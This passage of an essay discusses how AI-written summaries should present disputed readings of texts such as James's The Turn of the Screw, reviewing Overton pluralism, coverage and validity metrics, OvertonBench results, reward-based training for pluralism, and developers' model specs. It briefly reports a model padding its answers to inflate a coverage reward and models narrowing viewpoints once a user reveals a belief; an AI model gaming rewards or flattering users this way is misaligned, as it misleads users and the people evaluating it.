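The new version drops some of the drama to fit the warning at the end, which takes eight words, a fifth of the summary. It deliberately includes no evidence for either side, because it has space for only one more fact. Mentioning that Mrs. Grose sees nobody would favor the delusion reading, while mentioning that she recognizes Quint from the governess's description would favor the ghosts.

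A summary of about 150 words can include both:

> A young governess takes charge of two orphans, Miles and Flora, at a country house called Bly. She writes that she sees a strange man, whom the housekeeper, Mrs. Grose, identifies from her description as Peter Quint, a dead valet. The governess also reports seeing Miss Jessel, her dead predecessor, and becomes convinced that both want the children. By the lake she says that Miss Jessel is there, but Mrs. Grose sees nobody and Flora denies seeing anyone. In the last scene Miles names Quint, looks for him without seeing him and dies in the governess's arms, and James doesn't give the cause of death. Critics disagree about whether the ghosts are real. Some think they are, because the governess described Quint so exactly though she says she had never heard of him. Others think she imagines them, because nobody else reports seeing them. Still others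 think the question has no answer.

This version has 99 words on the story and 45 on the dispute. It still leaves out some good evidence, such as the governess's daydream about her employer just before the first apparition, and it doesn't name any critics or chapters. I would add those next.

A prompt for this kind of summary should probably request specific techniques, such as "attribute everything the governess sees to her". General requests, such as for accuracy or for equal attention to every speaker, mostly worked poorly in the studies of scientific and parliamentary summaries.

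### When does a dispute deserve a mention?

A long novel can have dozens of disputed points, and a summary that listed them all would be unreadable. Three questions help in choosing:

- Does the dispute change the text's main point? One way to find out is to summarize the text once under each reading. If the two summaries tell different stories, readers should know about the dispute.
- Do competent readers defend both sides from the text? Published criticism is the best evidence for novels, as court rulings and official statements are for laws and treaties.
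- What did the user ask for? Someone who wants a reminder of the plot needs less than someone who is deciding what the book means.

Here is how the first two questions apply to some examples.

| Dispute | Does it change the main point? | Do competent readers defend both sides? | Mention it in 40 words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the ghosts at Bly real? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does Resolution 242 require withdrawal from all the territories? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
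| Are Miles and Flora innocent? | Partly | Yes | No, but a longer summary should |
| Does the speaker of Wordsworth's poem confess to a murder? | Yes | Barely | No |
| What exactly did Miles say at school? | No | No, because James gives no evidence | No |

The second question is harder to answer for a novel published last month, because critics haven't written about it yet. An evaluator could instead ask whether the text supports a good case for each reading. Models could draft the two cases, but they can argue for almost anything, so a person would need to check that the quotations are real and, following Eco, that no other passage contradicts the reading.

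The user's request can also justify a one-sided summary. Someone who asks how Edmund Wilson read the novella wants Wilson's reading, and will know whose it is. But the user's own opinion shouldn't decide which readings a summary mentions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with what many people wrote on the same topics, and reports that the answers cover fewer viewpoints once the user reveals a belief. If summaries work the same way, a student who writes "I think the governess is mad, please summarize the story" would be less likely to hear about the other reading, though that student may need it more than most.

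The threshold for flagging a disputed reading should be lower when people will act on the summary. For example, a tenant who relied on a summary that invented "30 days' notice" could make an expensive mistake.

### False balance, clutter and evasiveness

Mentioning both sides can make a weak reading look as good as a strong one. Wikipedia's editors address this problem with a neutrality policy, under which articles should cover the significant views published in reliable sources, roughly in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A general article can leave out a view that only a tiny minority holds. An article on Wordsworth's poem would therefore discuss both Brooks's and Bateson's readings and give the murder reading a line at most.

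Giving each view space in proportion to how widely it is accepted works less well for interpretations than for facts, because it favors the dominant reading. In the 1780s, a summary that followed this rule would have given most of its space to an interpretation of Kant that he angrily rejected. A summarizer can partly correct for this by including the best evidence for a less popular reading, even if only in a clause.

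Another objection is that all these qualifications make summaries tiresome to read. Wikipedia deals with this by separating plot from interpretation. Editors may use a novel as the source for a plain description of its plot, but any interpretation needs a secondary source, such as published criticism, and usually goes in a separate section. Readers can then follow the plot without qualifications and see which parts of the article are interpretation.

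This arrangement has two weaknesses for a book like James's. An editor who writes "Miss Jessel appears by the lake" has interpreted the novella while seeming only to describe it, so the plot section still needs attribution. Readers also often see a plot summary without the rest of the article, for example when a search engine displays it alone. A short summary that has to stand by itself should therefore include a warning that the reading is disputed, as the 40-word version does. These signals add little clutter if most disputed points get three words of attribution and only the main one gets a sentence.

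People may also find "critics disagree" evasive, and sometimes it is. If the text settles a question, hedging is a mistake. In the Valentine's Day story from StorySumm, the narrator does eat his date's heart, and no summary should present that as one possible reading. If the text leaves a question open, saying so is informative, but a summarizer can also offer a judgment. For example, a summary of James could add, "The exact description of Quint is hard to explain if the governess imagined him, which slightly favors the ghosts." Readers can recognize this as an argument and disagree with it.

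A summary evades the dispute when it is vague, as in "Strange events at a country house end in tragedy." Neither camp would object to this, but readers would not learn what the story is about or what people disagree over.

### Presenting the range of reasonable views

Overton pluralism is AI researchers' term for the aim of presenting the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable at a given time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of the research, distinguishes this aim from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer about as often as people do, and steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request.

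Overton pluralism, in which a single response presents the range of reasonable views, suits summaries best. If 60 of 100 summaries of Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* treated the ghosts as real and 40 treated them as imaginary, the split might match critics' opinions exactly, but each reader would still get a one-sided summary. Steering a model toward a particular perspective helps only readers who already know which one to ask for.

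Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity as well as coverage. Applied to summaries, the two are:

- Coverage = defensible readings in the summary ÷ all defensible readings
- Validity = defensible readings in the summary ÷ all readings in the summary

Say that evaluators accept four readings of James's novella:

1. The ghosts are real and corrupt the children.
2. The ghosts are real but the children stay innocent.
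3. The governess imagines the ghosts.
4. The question has no answer.

A summary gives the first and third readings, and adds that Flora may have poisoned Miles. That last reading isn't defensible, because Flora has left Bly by the time Miles dies. The summary includes two of the four defensible readings, so its coverage is 50%. Two of the three readings it gives are defensible, so its validity is 67%.

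Coverage and validity both need to be measured because a model could improve its coverage just by listing every reading it could think of. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind when models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased the models' coverage of people's ideas from 21% to 50%. But the share of the models' ideas that resembled a person's, which is similar to validity, fell from 97% to 92%.

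Coverage also depends on how evaluators count readings. If they treated the first two readings of James as one, because both accept the ghosts as real, there would be three defensible readings and the same summary would score 67% for coverage. Wu and Bodhwani point out that who proposes and approves the views also affects the result. Any published score should therefore come with the list of readings used to calculate it.

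### How many viewpoints do models cover?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested coverage with OvertonBench, a benchmark of 60 questions. Fifteen are about politics and the rest are about everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft.

The team recruited 1,208 people in the United States and asked each of them three questions. For each question, participants wrote their own view, voted on whether they agreed with other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective. The team then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group holding it rated the answer at least 4 on average.

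On gun control, for example, the participants had six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33. Since 66% of the participants held one of those two viewpoints, o4-mini's score weighted by popularity was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

Across all 60 questions, adjusted scores ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3 to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. All the models beat the 0.169 they would have scored by covering exactly one viewpoint every time, but they missed more than half of the viewpoints. Pooling all eight answers to every question would have covered 69% of the viewpoints.

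These scores may make the models look worse than they are. About 60 people answered each question, and some viewpoints belonged to a single participant, so it isn't obvious that a good answer has to cover every viewpoint. The benchmark measures only coverage, so it doesn't penalize an answer for including a view that nobody holds.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues distinguish neutrality from pluralism. A model can seem neutral by giving one bland, centrist answer that leaves out other views, much like the vague summary of James. On the political questions, models that people had judged less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41), but with only seven models, this could easily be due to chance.

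Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted how people would have rated three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188. These scores are rough, because across the eight models that people did rate, the automatic scores have a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ones. Much of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gemini ranked first and people ranked seventh. The team reports a correlation of 0.88 between human and automatic rankings, but they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, so the other seven scores in each ranking still came from people.

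### Training models to give more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, also trained models to offer several views without being specifically asked. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and gradually shifts toward the kind that scores well.

The model first listed perspectives on a situation and then condensed its list into a paragraph. A program compared the list with a set of reference perspectives, which ChatGPT had written and people had reviewed. The model could earn:

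- up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives it covered
- up to 0.3 points for making its own perspectives different from one another
- up to 0.2 points for following the required format

Without the small reward for differences, one model's answers kept growing during training because it padded the list to raise its coverage.

The table shows average scores on the team's own test and on a version of OvertonBench in which Gemini 2.5 Flash did the judging.

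| Model | Team's own test | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with a request for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, without a request | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, with a request for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The training worked, since it brought a small model close to a much stronger one on a test that the team did not design. But GPT-5.4 did slightly better on that test with just a prompt. Someone who wants several views today may do about as well by asking a strong model for them as by using a specially trained one.

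This reward does not measure validity, which would be a gap if it were applied to disputed texts. Suppose a model listed both main readings of *The Turn of the Screw* and added that Flora poisoned Miles. The extra reading would match no reference, but the reward would not penalize it because it would count as different from the other two. A version for literature should deduct points for readings that the text contradicts.

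Neither OvertonBench nor Fu and colleagues tested summaries of a source text. Fu and colleagues' trained models condensed their own list of perspectives into a paragraph, and OvertonBench asks people and models for opinions. Unlike an opinion question, a request to summarize a novella doesn't suggest that there is anything to disagree about, so a model that handles opinion questions well could still overlook a dispute when summarizing. Overton pluralism has also had little testing of any kind. Only four of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed met their criteria for a study of it.

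### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says that models should help users make their own decisions, which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda" and being objective by default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, lists the relevant rules in the 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum." Users can override both, so a student could still ask for Wilson's reading alone.

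According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could also matter for summaries, since a request to "summarize how the ghosts corrupt the children" presupposes that the ghosts are real and that they corrupt the children.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, asks for balanced information on contested questions and neutral terms in place of loaded ones. It also warns against false balance. A good summary of a disputed text needs much the same things, but Anthropic seems to have had mainly political and moral questions in mind. A model could follow these rules carefully when someone asks about abortion and still treat "summarize this novella" as a request for plain facts.

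Both companies publish their rules and also use them in training. Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog that written principles shape the feedback given to its own models and OpenAI's, and guide the people who rate answers.

Published tests show that models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) covers 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements about how models should behave. It uses each developer's own models as judges and reports compliance gaps of up to 20%. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. The rate of frequent violations was 5 to 13 times as high in scenarios where models' answers differed most as it was elsewhere, and some of those scenarios involved direct conflicts between the Model Spec's principles. A summary of a disputed text could involve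 a similar conflict between giving the user a short, direct answer and representing the dispute.

Three leading models agreed only moderately when they judged whether answers followed the rules. Automatic judges might therefore also disagree about whether a summary treats a disputed reading fairly.

Neither of these tests focused on summaries, and nobody seems to have checked whether models follow the rules on contested questions when they summarize a disputed text. Researchers could test this by giving models such texts with a plain request for a summary, then asking readers from each camp to mark every sentence that takes a side.
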